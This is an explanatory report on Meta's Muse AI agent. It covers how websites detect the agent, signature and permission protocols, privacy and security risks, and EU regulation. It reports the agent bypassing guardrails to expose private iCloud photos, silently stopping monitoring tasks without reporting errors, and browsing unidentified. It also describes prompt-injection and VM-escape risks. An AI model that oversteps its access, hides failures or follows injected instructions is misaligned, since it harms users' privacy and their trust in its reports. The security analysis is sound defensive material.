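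Otherwise, she can let Muse do the research and buy the lamp herself. Muse should give her the lamp's exact name, model number and colour, along with the highest price that keeps the total within $80 after tax and delivery. She can then open the shop in Safari, check that the price still holds and pay with her own card. Link's refund guarantee for Muse purchases won't cover this order, so she should read the shop's returns policy first.

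## How a website can recognise Muse and decide whether to admit it

Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Tom Loosemore, who works with the consultancy Public Digital, investigated this in early October 2026 on WhenIsBins, a site he had built to tell British households when to put their bins out. In *How Agents Show Up* (Loosemore, 2026), he concluded that a website can recognise Muse's browser, but not as soon as it arrives. He also found that Muse gives its name to programming interfaces that request it.

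### Loosemore's test on a bin-collection site

People can look up a collection date on the WhenIsBins website. Programs can also get it through an API, which returns data without a web page, or through an MCP server, which does the same for AI models.

Over three days, Loosemore sent Muse through the lookup and repeated it himself on two computers and an Android phone, labelling which visits were Muse's. The site saved each request, including the visitor's network address and the headers, which are lines of technical information sent with the request. A script in the page then recorded what the browser reported about its screen, graphics and hardware. It also recorded the position and timing of mouse movements and key presses, but not the text typed.

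Loosemore wrote his first detection rule expecting Muse to appear as the Chrome browser on a Linux computer, connecting from Cloudflare or Fastly, two companies that carry traffic for many websites. The rule missed an unlabelled Muse visit. He then recorded five labelled browser sessions, and Muse's browser sent the same description of itself in all five.

| What the site could see | What Muse's browser showed | Value for recognising Muse |
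|---|---|---|
| Browser and system | Chrome 153 on Linux | Weak alone, because some people use the same combination |
| Agent's name or signature | None | None |
| Network address | Home connections in Southern California, on four networks | None |
| Language and time zone | British, like Loosemore's own | None alone |
| Graphics | Software instead of a graphics card | Strong |
| Hardware | 6 processor cores, 16 GB of memory | Weak alone |

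A rule that blocks data-centre addresses would have missed all five of these sessions, even though Muse's virtual computer is in Meta's cloud. Loosemore adds that traffic from the Mac app leaves through the user's own connection, so the address, language and time zone all agree, as they would for a person.

Muse's software graphics were the best clue, because all of Loosemore's own devices reported a real graphics card. He used only three devices, though, and people who work on a remote or virtual computer may have software graphics too. The way Muse clicked and typed also identified it. A site can detect these signs only after the page has loaded and its script has run. A shop could therefore check for them before accepting a login or an order, but could not use them to hide its first page from Muse.

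When Loosemore instead told Muse to use whatever method it thought best, it skipped the web pages and called the API every time. It did this from its own virtual computer using curl, a simple program for sending web requests. The site's one-page API guide asks agents to give their name in a header, and Muse did so.

Two weeks earlier, Muse had gone through the web pages like a person and had not declared itself, although it could have used the API then too. Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, recounts how a friend in the United States had asked it for his brother's bin collection dates. Meta may have changed Muse in the meantime, or the wording of the request may have made the difference. A site owner can reasonably publish an API and ask agents for their names, but shouldn't assume that Muse will always use the API or identify itself.

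Loosemore calls the research "quick and dirty". He used one Muse account on one site, where nobody signs in or pays. Muse might behave differently on a shopping site, where it has to choose products and check out.

He also ran the test on two competitors, Instinct and OpenClaw, using four different AI models for OpenClaw. Figures from a much larger set of websites suggest that Muse is not unusual in visiting sites without identifying itself. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, found no verified identity in 97.7 per cent of legitimate agent sessions on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September.

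### How much traffic comes from Muse

HUMAN Security, which also sells bot detection, published its October figures on 9 November. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse sent 59 per cent of the agent requests HUMAN counted, up from about 40 per cent in September. ChatGPT Agent came second with 15.9 per cent. Total agent traffic was 2.6 times its September level.

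Across all agents, 85 per cent of requests went to product and search pages and 1.9 per cent to checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled in October, but their share fell because total traffic grew faster.

These percentages count requests, and one shopping trip can involve many of them. If Muse opens 20 pages to compare lamps and then buys one, checkout may account for only one request in 21. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives a figure for whole sessions, using data from Microsoft's analytics service Clarity: 25 per cent reached a checkout. It notes that the data ended on 9 September and covered only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Neither figure shows how often Muse completes a purchase.

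HUMAN sampled only the websites it protects, whose owners had enough trouble with bots to pay for help. A local club's website may see a very different mix of traffic. Detection firms can also count only the agents they recognise. DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN, put Muse at 33 per cent of agentic browser requests in September, but it could detect Muse only in the last nine days of the month.

Muse accounts for a large share of agent traffic but a tiny share of all traffic. Packer's detection service recorded 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days up to late November, of which 0.2 per cent were agents and 44 per cent were other bots. Packer sells agent detection, so he has little reason to understate agents' share, but his sample covers only a few dozen customers. It also includes only visitors with a full browser, so it would miss Muse calling an API with curl.

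Suppose the shop that sold the teacher her lamp has 50,000 visitors a month. At Packer's rates, about 100 would be agents and 22,000 would be other bots. If Muse's share were the same as in HUMAN's data, about 60 of the 100 agents would be Muse. For now, this shop has more reason to worry about the other bots.

### Web Bot Auth: how a signature identifies Muse

A site owner who asks agents for a name can't be sure that the answer is true. Any program can call itself Muse, and Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*, describes malicious bots that pose as trusted AI tools. Web Bot Auth lets a website check the name. It works with a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, as follows:

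1. The agent's operator, here Meta, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard location on its website.
2. For each request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature. It adds three headers, which contain the signature, a list of what the signature covers and a pointer to the directory.
3. The website, or the security company in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Without the private key, nobody can produce a signature that passes.

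The website must also check that the directory is Meta's, because an impostor could create its own keys, publish its own directory and sign its requests correctly. In October 2025 Cloudflare published a format for shared lists of directories, so that each website does not have to find and check directories alone.

A valid signature shows that a request came from whoever controls Meta's private key, but not which customer sent Muse, what that customer allowed or whether Muse chose the right product. If a prompt injection caused Muse to change the delivery address on an order, the request could still have a valid signature. A shop therefore still needs its usual protections against fraud and mistakes.

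Loosemore found no signatures in Muse's browser sessions. Meta appears to have started adding them a few days later. Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at DataDome, wrote on 30 October that Meta had been signing some requests since around 12 October and was increasing the number. The signed requests came from Muse and from Meta-WebIndexer, a program that collects web pages for search. Segura called this silent testing, which was his interpretation because Meta had announced nothing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's public documentation on its crawlers did not mention Web Bot Auth either.

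Segura said that DataDome still saw "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, but gave no percentage. Neither company appears to have published one since, so it is unclear how much of Muse's traffic is signed now. A website that admitted only signed requests would probably have turned away most Muse users in October. Until signing is more common, a valid signature is a good reason to believe that a request comes from Muse, but a website can infer little about a visitor from a missing one.

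Web Bot Auth may also change. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted it as a working draft on 1 September 2026. Small sites will probably do best to let their hosting or security provider check signatures for them, as DataDome already does for its customers.

### The Personal Agent Protocol: what the customer has allowed

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's operator, while the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, deals with the customer's permission. Meta announced Poppy on 6 October with Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. Genesys, Instinct, NiCE, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart joined them. The protocol's website, *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, presents it as an alternative to the choice companies face at present, which is to block the agent or let it sign in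 as the customer, with the power to do anything the customer can.

Suppose the teacher asks Muse to return her lamp to a shop that supports the protocol. Muse first reads poppy.json, a file on the shop's website that lists the shop's interfaces and the permissions an agent may request. Muse can ask about the returns policy as a guest, but the teacher must sign in on the shop's own page before it can see her order. There she decides what Muse may do. As with a connector, Muse then receives a token instead of her password. She or the shop can cancel the access later. A shop can also let agents sign in with the customer's password, which is more convenient but exposes the password to more software.

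Once the customer has signed in, the shop can tell which customer Muse is acting for and what she has allowed it to do. The same session covers the shop's API, its web pages and its own AI agent, if it has one. In a conversation, each side also states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

The first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol offered only two levels of access, reading and writing. Version 1.0 lets companies define narrower permissions. A shop could let Muse see orders without changing them, and require a separate permission for saved addresses. It can also mark which permissions allow irreversible changes. But the developers have not finished signed approvals or payments tied to an approval, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, so the protocol does not yet give a shop cryptographic proof that the customer approved a particular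 purchase.

The specification promised for October appeared on 9 October. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counted four drafts in a month, and Sierra announced version 1.0 on 13 November. By then more than 100 companies had signed up as design partners, which help develop and test the protocol. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Visa joined in October. Anthropic, Google and Amazon were not among the named partners on 11 October, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by poppy.md, an independent tracker.

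A partner company's website does not necessarily work with the protocol. Partners can also support competing methods, as Stripe and Shopify had already done by joining one run by Visa, Dina (2026) noted in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*. Visa's protocol mainly proves an agent's identity, so a shop could use both.

The companies named in the November announcement had reached different stages:

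| Company | What it offered in November |
|---|---|
| Meta | Muse looks for the protocol first on every website it visits |
| Shopify | Every shop publishes the file automatically |
| Mercury, a financial services company | Agents can check balances, review transactions and request payments, subject to the account's approval rules |
| Turkish Airlines | Agents can look up fares, flights and bookings, but can't yet complete a purchase within the conversation |
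| Synchrony, a consumer lender | It is still exploring how agents could help people find products and financing |

Shopify's decision put the file on a very large number of shops at once. But when 박 checked three of them and Mercury on 17 November, all four still published files for version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supports only 1.0 cannot use them. Muse may support both versions, and the companies may have updated their files since. Shop owners can check the version number in their own site's file before relying on it.

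### Admit, limit, redirect or refuse

A website can set different rules for different pages. The lamp shop might allow agents on its product pages but be stricter on pages where customers change an address or use a saved card.

Admitting Muse like any other visitor requires no setup and suits pages that anyone may read, such as opening hours or bin dates. However, agents can put extra load on a site. In *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce*, Hutchinson (2026) gives the example of agents that refresh a page 500 times a minute to be first to a new product, and points out that thousands of them could crash a site. A shop that admits agents also takes on the cost of returns and the risks of an agent with full use of a customer's account.

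The owner can admit agents but limit what any visitor can do. A cap on requests per minute, or a confirmation email before an address change, works without identifying Muse. Limits that apply only to agents depend on clues such as software graphics, which Meta could remove at any time by changing Muse's browser. Limits that are too strict will inconvenience some human customers.

Loosemore's October results support a third option, directing agents to an API or another interface made for them. As with a connector, Muse then gets exact data and the shop controls what it can do. But someone has to build and maintain the interface unless the shop's platform provides one. If ten of the 100 agents that visit the lamp shop each month place an order, and the shop makes $20 on each order, it would earn $200 a month, probably too little to pay a developer to build an interface just for agents. A shop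 on Shopify already has one, so it has much less to lose by trying this option.

In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026), the consultant Mark Neely argues that a business can lose profit even if it pays no fees, because agents compare offers in seconds and give little weight to brands or suggested extras. A company that sees sessions at many shops could also learn more about demand than any single shop. The protocol's open licence lets anyone use it but doesn't remove these problems. Neely advises businesses to ask who sets the default terms, who governs the standard and whether agents outside it can still reach them.

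Refusing agents makes most sense where security matters most, as at a bank. If the lamp shop refuses them, it loses any sales they would have brought, perhaps $200 a month for now, and the teacher may buy from a competitor. The loss would grow if more people shopped through agents. The block will also be incomplete, since Muse can connect from a home internet address without identifying itself.

If websites use signatures mainly to turn agents away, Meta has less reason to sign its requests. Arkose Labs' *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* predicts that agents will identify themselves at checkout, where this helps a payment go through, but not at login pages, where it could get them blocked. Arkose has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells protection for login pages, but agents do have this incentive. A shop can encourage agents to identify themselves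 by, for example, giving signed agents fewer human-verification checks on product pages. If it still refuses them elsewhere, it should clearly tell customers to complete the task themselves.

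## The privacy and security risks of giving Muse access

A website can limit what Muse does on its pages, but users have to decide how much of their data the agent can reach. Meta, or another company that Muse interacts with, might use that data in ways users don't want. An attacker could also get hold of it, or Muse could reveal it by mistake.

### Meta's promises about advertising and training

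Meta (2026) promised at launch that Muse would not share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual computers, with Meta's ad systems. Meta treats its other AI products differently. Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*, published before Muse came out, reports that a change to the company's general privacy policy lets Meta use people's interactions with its AI services, including their prompts, to target ads on its social media platforms.

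It therefore matters which assistant a person uses. Someone who asks Meta AI, the older assistant, about back pain may later see ads for mattresses on Instagram. If Meta keeps its promise, asking Muse the same question should not lead to such ads. WhatsApp offers both assistants, so a person could easily type a private question into the wrong chat.

It is unclear whether the terms that apply to Muse repeat the promise. Muse is one of Meta's AI services, so the general policy could cover it unless another document makes an exception. Users should check the privacy policy linked from the app for such an exception before they connect anything sensitive. Even if the terms don't repeat the promise, Meta made it publicly in the announcement, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks a public promise about privacy.

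The promise covers conversations and stored data, but does not clearly cover telemetry, which could include how often someone uses Muse. Meta can also get information from online shops, many of which report visits and purchases to Meta to measure how well their ads work. If Muse buys the teacher's lamp from one of these shops, the shop may report the sale to Meta, just as it might if she had bought the lamp herself.

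Meta can also train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. It is unclear whether opting out covers conversations Meta has already collected, so the best time to change the setting is before the first task. Opting out does not stop Muse from sending data to the model during a task.

### What other companies receive

Meta's promises do not bind the companies that Muse deals with. If the designer asks Muse to book a physiotherapist, the clinic receives her name, phone number and whatever Muse writes about her injury. The clinic's own privacy policy then applies. Telling Muse to forget the injury or disconnecting her accounts won't remove these details from the clinic's records.

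Muse may also share more information than a task needs. A booking form might have an optional box for medical history, and an agent that has read the user's email could fill it in. The user can prevent this by telling Muse to complete only the required fields and reading the form before approving it.

WhatsApp's encryption does not solve this problem. It keeps a chat between two people private because only their devices can read the messages. In a chat with Muse, a computer in Meta's cloud is at the other end and has to read the messages to act on them.

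### Whether Meta can read what is on the virtual computer

Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's virtual computer, but it technically can. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs confirmed this to *Wired*, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Users therefore have to trust Meta both to enforce its own rules and to keep intruders out, because an intruder who gained the same access as Meta's engineers would not be bound by those rules. A court could also order Meta to hand over data it can read.

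Meta plans to remove this ability with Muse Confidential VM. Each virtual computer would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server's hardware that keeps data encrypted even while programs are using it. The user would keep the only key on their own device. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working with Meta on the technology.

With this version, a curious employee, an intruder or a court would get only encrypted data from Meta. Meta promises that the encryption will cover conversations as well as stored data. However, the AI model does not run on the user's virtual computer, so Meta will presumably have to protect the computers that run the model too. It is unclear how Meta will do this.

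Confidential VM would do little about the other risks. Muse would still have to read the user's email to work on it, so a prompt injection could mislead it. The clinic would still receive the booking form. Users might also lose their data if they lost the key.

In September Meta promised Confidential VM for "later this year". The company does not appear to have released it by early December, when Muse reached the European Union. Until it does, it is safest to assume that Meta could read anything people give Muse.

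### Problems in tests before the launch

Some Meta employees reported serious problems with the agent in the week of the launch. Reuters saw their internal posts, and its report appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*. In one case, an employee asked the agent to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

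Mathrubhumi links incidents of this kind to prompt injection, citing an analysis by DeepStation. Reuters' account of the photos mentions no hidden instruction, and the agent seems to have gone too far while carrying out an ordinary request. Several of Meta's defences, such as marking text from untrusted sources, are aimed at attackers and help much less when the problem starts with the user's own request. It is therefore safer not to give the agent access to private photos.

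Other employees found Muse unreliable. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, complained that the app kept logging him out, sometimes several times within a few minutes. Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them, and sometimes turned the monitoring off for no apparent reason. A user would think the monitoring was still running.

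In a more positive post, one employee said Muse was so useful for planning a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant".

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters the company had postponed the release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work had allowed Meta to "hit the minimum bar we needed to" before releasing it to the public. He also said nobody could promise Muse would never make a mistake.

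Meta fixed another flaw immediately before the launch. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported on 5 October that the flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. In a VM escape, someone breaks out of a virtual machine and into the systems around it, so an escape also threatens the separation between one user's machine and another's. The public did not learn of the flaw until almost four weeks after the launch.

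### Flaws found after the launch

On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who previously worked for NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app. *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* (Arntz, 2026) summarises the original report by Ars Technica. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known before its maker has fixed it. Malicious software already running on a Mac could use this one to take over the user's Muse account without any special permission from macOS. Wardle showed what an attacker could do with a hijacked session by locating a linked iPhone in Barcelona, Columbus reported.

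Meta fixed the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. *Muse Mac App Security Flaw Allows Hackers to Exploit the AI Agent* (Qureshi, 2026) quotes Singleton's reply. He stressed that the attack was local, so it required malicious code on the user's own computer, and called the practical risk "quite low".

Singleton was right that the flaw could not infect a clean Mac. But Wardle pointed out that attackers can trick people into running malicious code, and Arntz notes that criminals already do this to Mac users. Arntz adds that an agent makes an infection worse, because ordinary malware has to search for passwords, documents and chats one by one, while an agent may already have access to all of them through one account. The flaw probably put few people at risk, but they could have lost a great deal.

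The attack did not break through the protections on Meta's virtual computers, according to Columbus. It is unclear whether someone who hijacked a session could also have answered approval requests. If so, the requests would have given little protection, because they rely on the user answering them.

In November, researchers at NebuSec described a chain of flaws that could have exposed users' private chats. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 24 November that an attack required only one malicious web page. This is more worrying for iPad owners than the Mac flaw, because they are much more likely to come across a malicious web page than to have malicious software on an iPad. Meta has probably fixed these flaws, since researchers usually wait for a fix before publishing.

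None of these reports describes criminals using the flaws against Muse's customers. More flaws will almost certainly turn up, and when Meta launched Muse, it opened a reward programme to anyone who reports a security problem. Sheasha gives the top reward as $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. High rewards give researchers a reason to report a flaw to Meta instead of selling it. They also suggest that Meta still takes the danger of prompt injection seriously.

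### The critics' arguments and Meta's answers

Wardle's advice on Muse was "Please don't install", and AppleInsider told iPad owners the same. The argument against installing it is that an agent with access to someone's email, files and money is a valuable target, and people who never install it avoid that risk. Meta says it designed Muse expecting attacks, and that its protections limit the damage.

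The advice is more persuasive for the Mac than for the iPad. On a Mac, Muse may have permission to read files and messages, and the app keeps running after the user closes its window. iPadOS gives Muse far less access to the device. But someone who uses Muse on both has one account, so an attacker who takes over that account through the Mac also gets the email and files they connected on the iPad. People who want to try Muse with the least risk can skip the Mac app and connect very few services.

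Slobodan Manic, a columnist for Search Engine Journal, accuses Meta of telling the general public less than it tells engineers. His *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* (2026) compares the launch announcement with Sheasha's technical account. In the announcement, Meta describes protections "that no other agent provides" and never mentions prompt injection. Sheasha writes openly about attacks and mistakes.

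Manic has a point. Meta markets Muse to people with no technical experience, and few of them will read a 20-minute engineering article before they connect their email. A sentence about attacks in the announcement would have helped them more than the claim to be better than every other agent. Meta can fairly reply that it published both documents on the same day and that anyone can read them. Shah also acknowledged in his interview with Reuters that mistakes are possible.

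Manic also notes that Muse's web browsing appears as the user's own activity, a detail found only in the technical account. A website may therefore attribute Muse's actions to the user, who may have to explain a rude review or too many login attempts.

Some distrust comes from how Meta has handled privacy in other products. In July 2026 it released Muse Image, a separate tool that could generate pictures of people from the photos on their public Instagram accounts. Adults with public accounts were included unless they opted out. Meta withdrew the feature within days, admitting it had "missed the mark", The Next Web reported. Meta deserves credit for acting quickly, but it had again chosen a default that suited itself and corrected it only after people complained. That is a good reason to check Muse's settings instead of relying on the defaults.

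Jason Aten and Meta disagree about whether Muse read his messages without permission. An apology or a denial from Meta isn't enough for other users to know whether they can trust the app. They would need to check what it had opened, and macOS doesn't give most people an easy way to do that. Anyone who would be seriously harmed if Muse read their messages is safer keeping the app off the Mac that holds them.

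### Which accounts to connect

The table starts with the accounts where a mistake by Muse could do the most harm. The likelihood of a mistake with a particular account is hard to estimate, but the harm it would do is much easier to work out.

| Account | What could go wrong | Sensible access at first |
|---|---|---|
| Main email account | An attacker resets the passwords to other accounts | None; use a second address for errands |
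| Bank, investments and pension | Money leaves the account and is hard to recover | None; give Muse a downloaded statement if it needs one |
| Health records, private photos and text messages | Private information gets out for good | None, or a single file |
| An employer's or client's accounts | Other people's data leaks, or the user breaks a contract | None without the owner's permission |
| Door locks, cameras and cars | A door opens, or someone learns that the house is empty | None; lights and heating are safer |
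| Mailing lists and public pages | Thousands of people receive the wrong message | Drafts only |
| Cloud storage | Muse deletes or overwrites documents | One folder, with a backup elsewhere |
| Shops | The wrong product arrives | Purchases with approval and a one-time card |
| Calendar | The user misses an appointment | Reading and editing |

The main email account comes first because most other services send their password-reset links there. An attacker could get one of these links with read access alone. The designer could create a second address for bookings and deliveries, and forward a client's message to it when she wants help with a reply. This is less convenient than connecting her whole mailbox, but Muse would see only a handful of messages rather than ten years of email.

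Some people will need a different order. A therapist's calendar contains patients' names, so it belongs with the health records. A shop owner may depend so heavily on a mailing list that one bad email would do more harm than a stolen card.

The risk also depends on which accounts are connected at the same time. Meta wrote its Agents Rule of Two for developers, but users can apply it by keeping private data out of Muse's reach while it reads unfamiliar websites. The designer can disconnect her accounting software before Muse researches suppliers on dozens of such sites. She can reconnect it when she has chosen a supplier and wants to compare the price with last year's costs.

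It is sensible to start with an account near the bottom of the table and use it for a week or two before adding another. If something goes wrong, the cause will be easier to find. Where Muse offers the choice, a permission that ends with the task is safer than one that lasts until the user remembers to remove it.

### How to find out what Muse did

Users should check Muse's work after the first task with a new account, and then perhaps once a month.

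1. **Read Muse's audit trail.** Compare it with what you asked for. Look for unfamiliar recipients, actions at times when you had no task running, and services that had nothing to do with the job.
2. **Check the other service's records.** Meta keeps the audit trail, so a second source is useful. Look in the sent and deleted folders of your email, the order history at a shop and the version history of a shared document. Muse took nine seconds to add a row to a Google Sheet in Columbus's test, so you may not notice a change as it happens.
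3. **Match browser visits by time.** A website may record Muse's visits as yours. If your bank's login history shows a visit at 3:10 am, see whether Muse's audit trail has one at the same time. If it doesn't, someone else may have your password.
4. **Review every route into the account.** Look at the service's list of connected apps, and then at its list of API keys, which are codes that let a program use an account. Columbus warns that a key someone has given to Muse does not create the kind of authorisation that shows up among connected apps.
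5. **If something is wrong, cut off access first.** Disconnect the service in Muse, remove Muse in the service's own settings, cancel any API keys and sign out of all sessions. Then save a copy of the audit trail, change the password if you see a login you can't explain, and warn anyone who received a message or file by mistake.

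## Why Europe waited three months for Muse

Muse reached the European Union on 7 December 2026, three months after its American launch, and it is unclear why Meta waited. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) and articles on the EU launch by Faisal and GeekRadar give no reason from Meta. The most likely explanation is that Meta first had to settle with European regulators how it could use people's private messages. This explanation is based on the timing of events, and neither side has confirmed it.

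### From the United States to the EU

Canada, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom got Muse before the EU, and Faisal also lists Australia and Brazil. Meta was therefore releasing Muse in stages, and some of Europe's wait may have been ordinary scheduling.

On 30 November European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that Meta had told the Commission about the coming launch. Companies don't generally need the Commission's approval to release an AI agent, so Meta was only giving notice. A week later the app appeared in European app stores, and people in Romania and Germany were among the first to see it, Vegvari reported. Meta announced the launch later that day.

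### Possible reasons for the delay

Some commentators blamed regulation for the delay. The Swedish business site Breakit, one of the sources for Techkoll's *Metas AI-agent Muse har dykt upp i appbutiker i EU* (2026), suggested that Meta had been afraid of the EU's rules. Meta did not give this as a reason.

Stronger evidence comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's handling of personal data for the whole EU because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) appeared on 4 December, three days before the launch. It describes talks "in recent weeks" with several global technology companies. Some had planned to train AI models on data their agents extracted from private messages. The regulator called this "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users"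 and said it broke EU law. The companies then promised not to do it.

The statement doesn't name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge* also notes. Meta was probably one of them, because it was about to launch an agent that reads email, and its EU announcement contained the same promise not to train models on interactions that include private messages, such as emails or Instagram direct messages.

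These talks could explain why Muse arrived in December rather than November. They explain less well why Meta left Europe out in September, since "recent weeks" may not go back that far. Meta may have expected objections and started elsewhere, or needed time to sign up local shops and travel companies.

The British launch suggests that privacy law did not rule out an earlier release in the EU. The UK kept most of the EU's data protection rules after leaving, yet people there got Muse two weeks sooner. Meta also talked to the British regulator before that launch.

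Meta had also been through a much longer delay with Meta AI, its older assistant. *Meta Rolls Out AI Assistant Across Europe* (2025) reports that Meta AI came out in the United States in 2023, but that Meta paused the European release because of regulatory concerns. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the regulator had raised concerns about training AI on public social media posts. Meta AI reached 41 European countries in March 2025, as a text-only assistant in six languages. The regulator still wanted a further report from Meta that October, as Kroet (2025) explains in *Meta's AI tool's better, but we're still watching it, says Irish watchdog*. The training plan excluded private posts, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*. An agent connected to a mailbox raises a harder problem because it needs to read private messages.

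### The GDPR and other people's messages

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis, one of six accepted justifications, for each use it makes of personal data. Three matter most for an agent: the person has consented, the company needs the data to fulfil a contract with that person, or the company has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh.

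The table shows which legal basis would probably fit each use of data if the freelance designer from the earlier examples lived in the EU. Meta may rely on a different one.

| Use of data | Likely legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Muse checks her calendar to arrange a call | Contract, because she asked for the service | Muse should use no more data than the task needs |
| Muse reads a client's email to draft her reply | Legitimate interests | The client probably doesn't know about Muse |
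| The email mentions the client's illness | Legitimate interests, plus an exception for sensitive data | The usual exception is explicit consent, which the client has not given |
| Meta trains a model on her conversations | Legitimate interests | She must be able to object |

The client has no contract with Meta and never chose to use Muse. To rely on legitimate interests, Meta would have to show that someone has a real interest in Muse reading the email, that reading it is necessary, and that the client's privacy does not outweigh that interest. Reading one message to answer it could well pass this test. Keeping the message for years and drawing on it in unrelated tasks would be harder to justify.

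The client also has the right to object, but can use it only after finding out about Muse. The Data Protection Commission raised this problem in December, noting that people who write to an agent's user probably don't know about the agent. Meta's promise about training doesn't solve the problem, because Muse still has to read a message to work on it.

The designer has her own duties under the GDPR because she uses Muse for business. The law exempts purely personal activities, such as planning a birthday party. She should mention Muse in the privacy notice she gives clients. If Meta handles their data on her behalf, she also needs a contract with Meta that sets out what it may do with the data. She should check whether Meta offers one for Muse before she connects her work email.

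### Training on users' data

As in the United States, training is on by default. According to GeekRadar, the switch is under Settings > Data controls > "Help improve our AI models". A setting that is already on does not count as consent under the GDPR, so Meta presumably relies on legitimate interests instead.

According to Meta's guide, turning the switch off also keeps earlier conversations out of future development. It probably won't undo any training Meta has already done on them.

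Private messages are excluded from training whatever the setting, but other sensitive data may not be. If the designer connects a fitness app, her heart rate and weight might be used for training, because they are not private messages. The Irish regulator has secured promises from several companies about health data and similar information, but talks on this were still going on in December. The designer should turn off training before she connects the app.

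### Whether the Digital Markets Act covers Muse

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law meant to stop the largest technology companies from using their size to shut out competitors. According to the European Commission, it applies only to companies designated as gatekeepers, and only to the services named in the designation. Meta is a gatekeeper, and its designated services include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but not Muse.

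That could change, because the law's list of services includes virtual assistants, which it defines broadly as software that handles requests and gives access to other services. Muse seems to fit this description, but the law firm Hogan Lovells considers it unclear how the DMA applies to AI agents. The usual threshold is 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and Muse is unlikely to be near that so soon after arriving in Europe. The Commission can designate a smaller service after an investigation, but it has no obvious reason to hurry.

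The DMA still limits what Meta can do with Muse. Meta needs a user's consent to combine personal data from Instagram, a designated service, with data from its other services, including those that are not designated. If the user refuses, Meta must still offer them an equivalent service that uses less of their data.

In its EU announcement, Meta suggests using Muse to find fashion in Milan from the user's saved Reels, Instagram's short videos. The list of saved Reels is Instagram data, so Muse needs the user's consent to see it. Connecting Instagram in Muse's settings might count as consent if the screen makes clear which data Muse will receive and what Meta will use it for. A user who declines should still be able to ask Muse for shops in Milan.

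Under the same rule, Meta would also need consent to personalise Instagram using what people tell Muse. So in the EU, this law backs up part of Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations away from its ad systems.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this rule for failing to give Facebook and Instagram users a proper choice of a service that used less of their data. Meta appealed, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission suspects Meta of hindering free competition*.

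### Competing assistants on WhatsApp

Europeans can talk to Muse in WhatsApp, but Meta can't reserve the app for its own assistant. It had banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp and later let them back in for a fee. Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reported that on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to give them free access during its investigation. The order can last up to three years, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

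Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* points out that the Commission brought this case under general competition law, although it has designated WhatsApp under the DMA. Competition law applies whether or not a service has been designated, so the Commission could also use it against Muse.

Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that Meta will appeal against the order, which the company calls "regulatory overreach subsidised by the many European companies that pay". Meta risks a fine of up to 10 per cent of its turnover if it disobeys. Under the order, users should be able to use a competing agent in the same app as Muse, provided the agent's maker wants to offer it there.

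### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Its heaviest requirements are for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and would not normally apply to an assistant that books a ski trip. Some other parts of the law were already in force when Muse launched:

- **Banned practices.** Nobody may offer AI that causes serious harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses such as old age or a disability. An agent that used someone's dementia to push them into ruinous purchases could break this rule.
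- **Duties for general-purpose models.** The maker of a model such as Muse Spark must document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The most powerful models also need risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.
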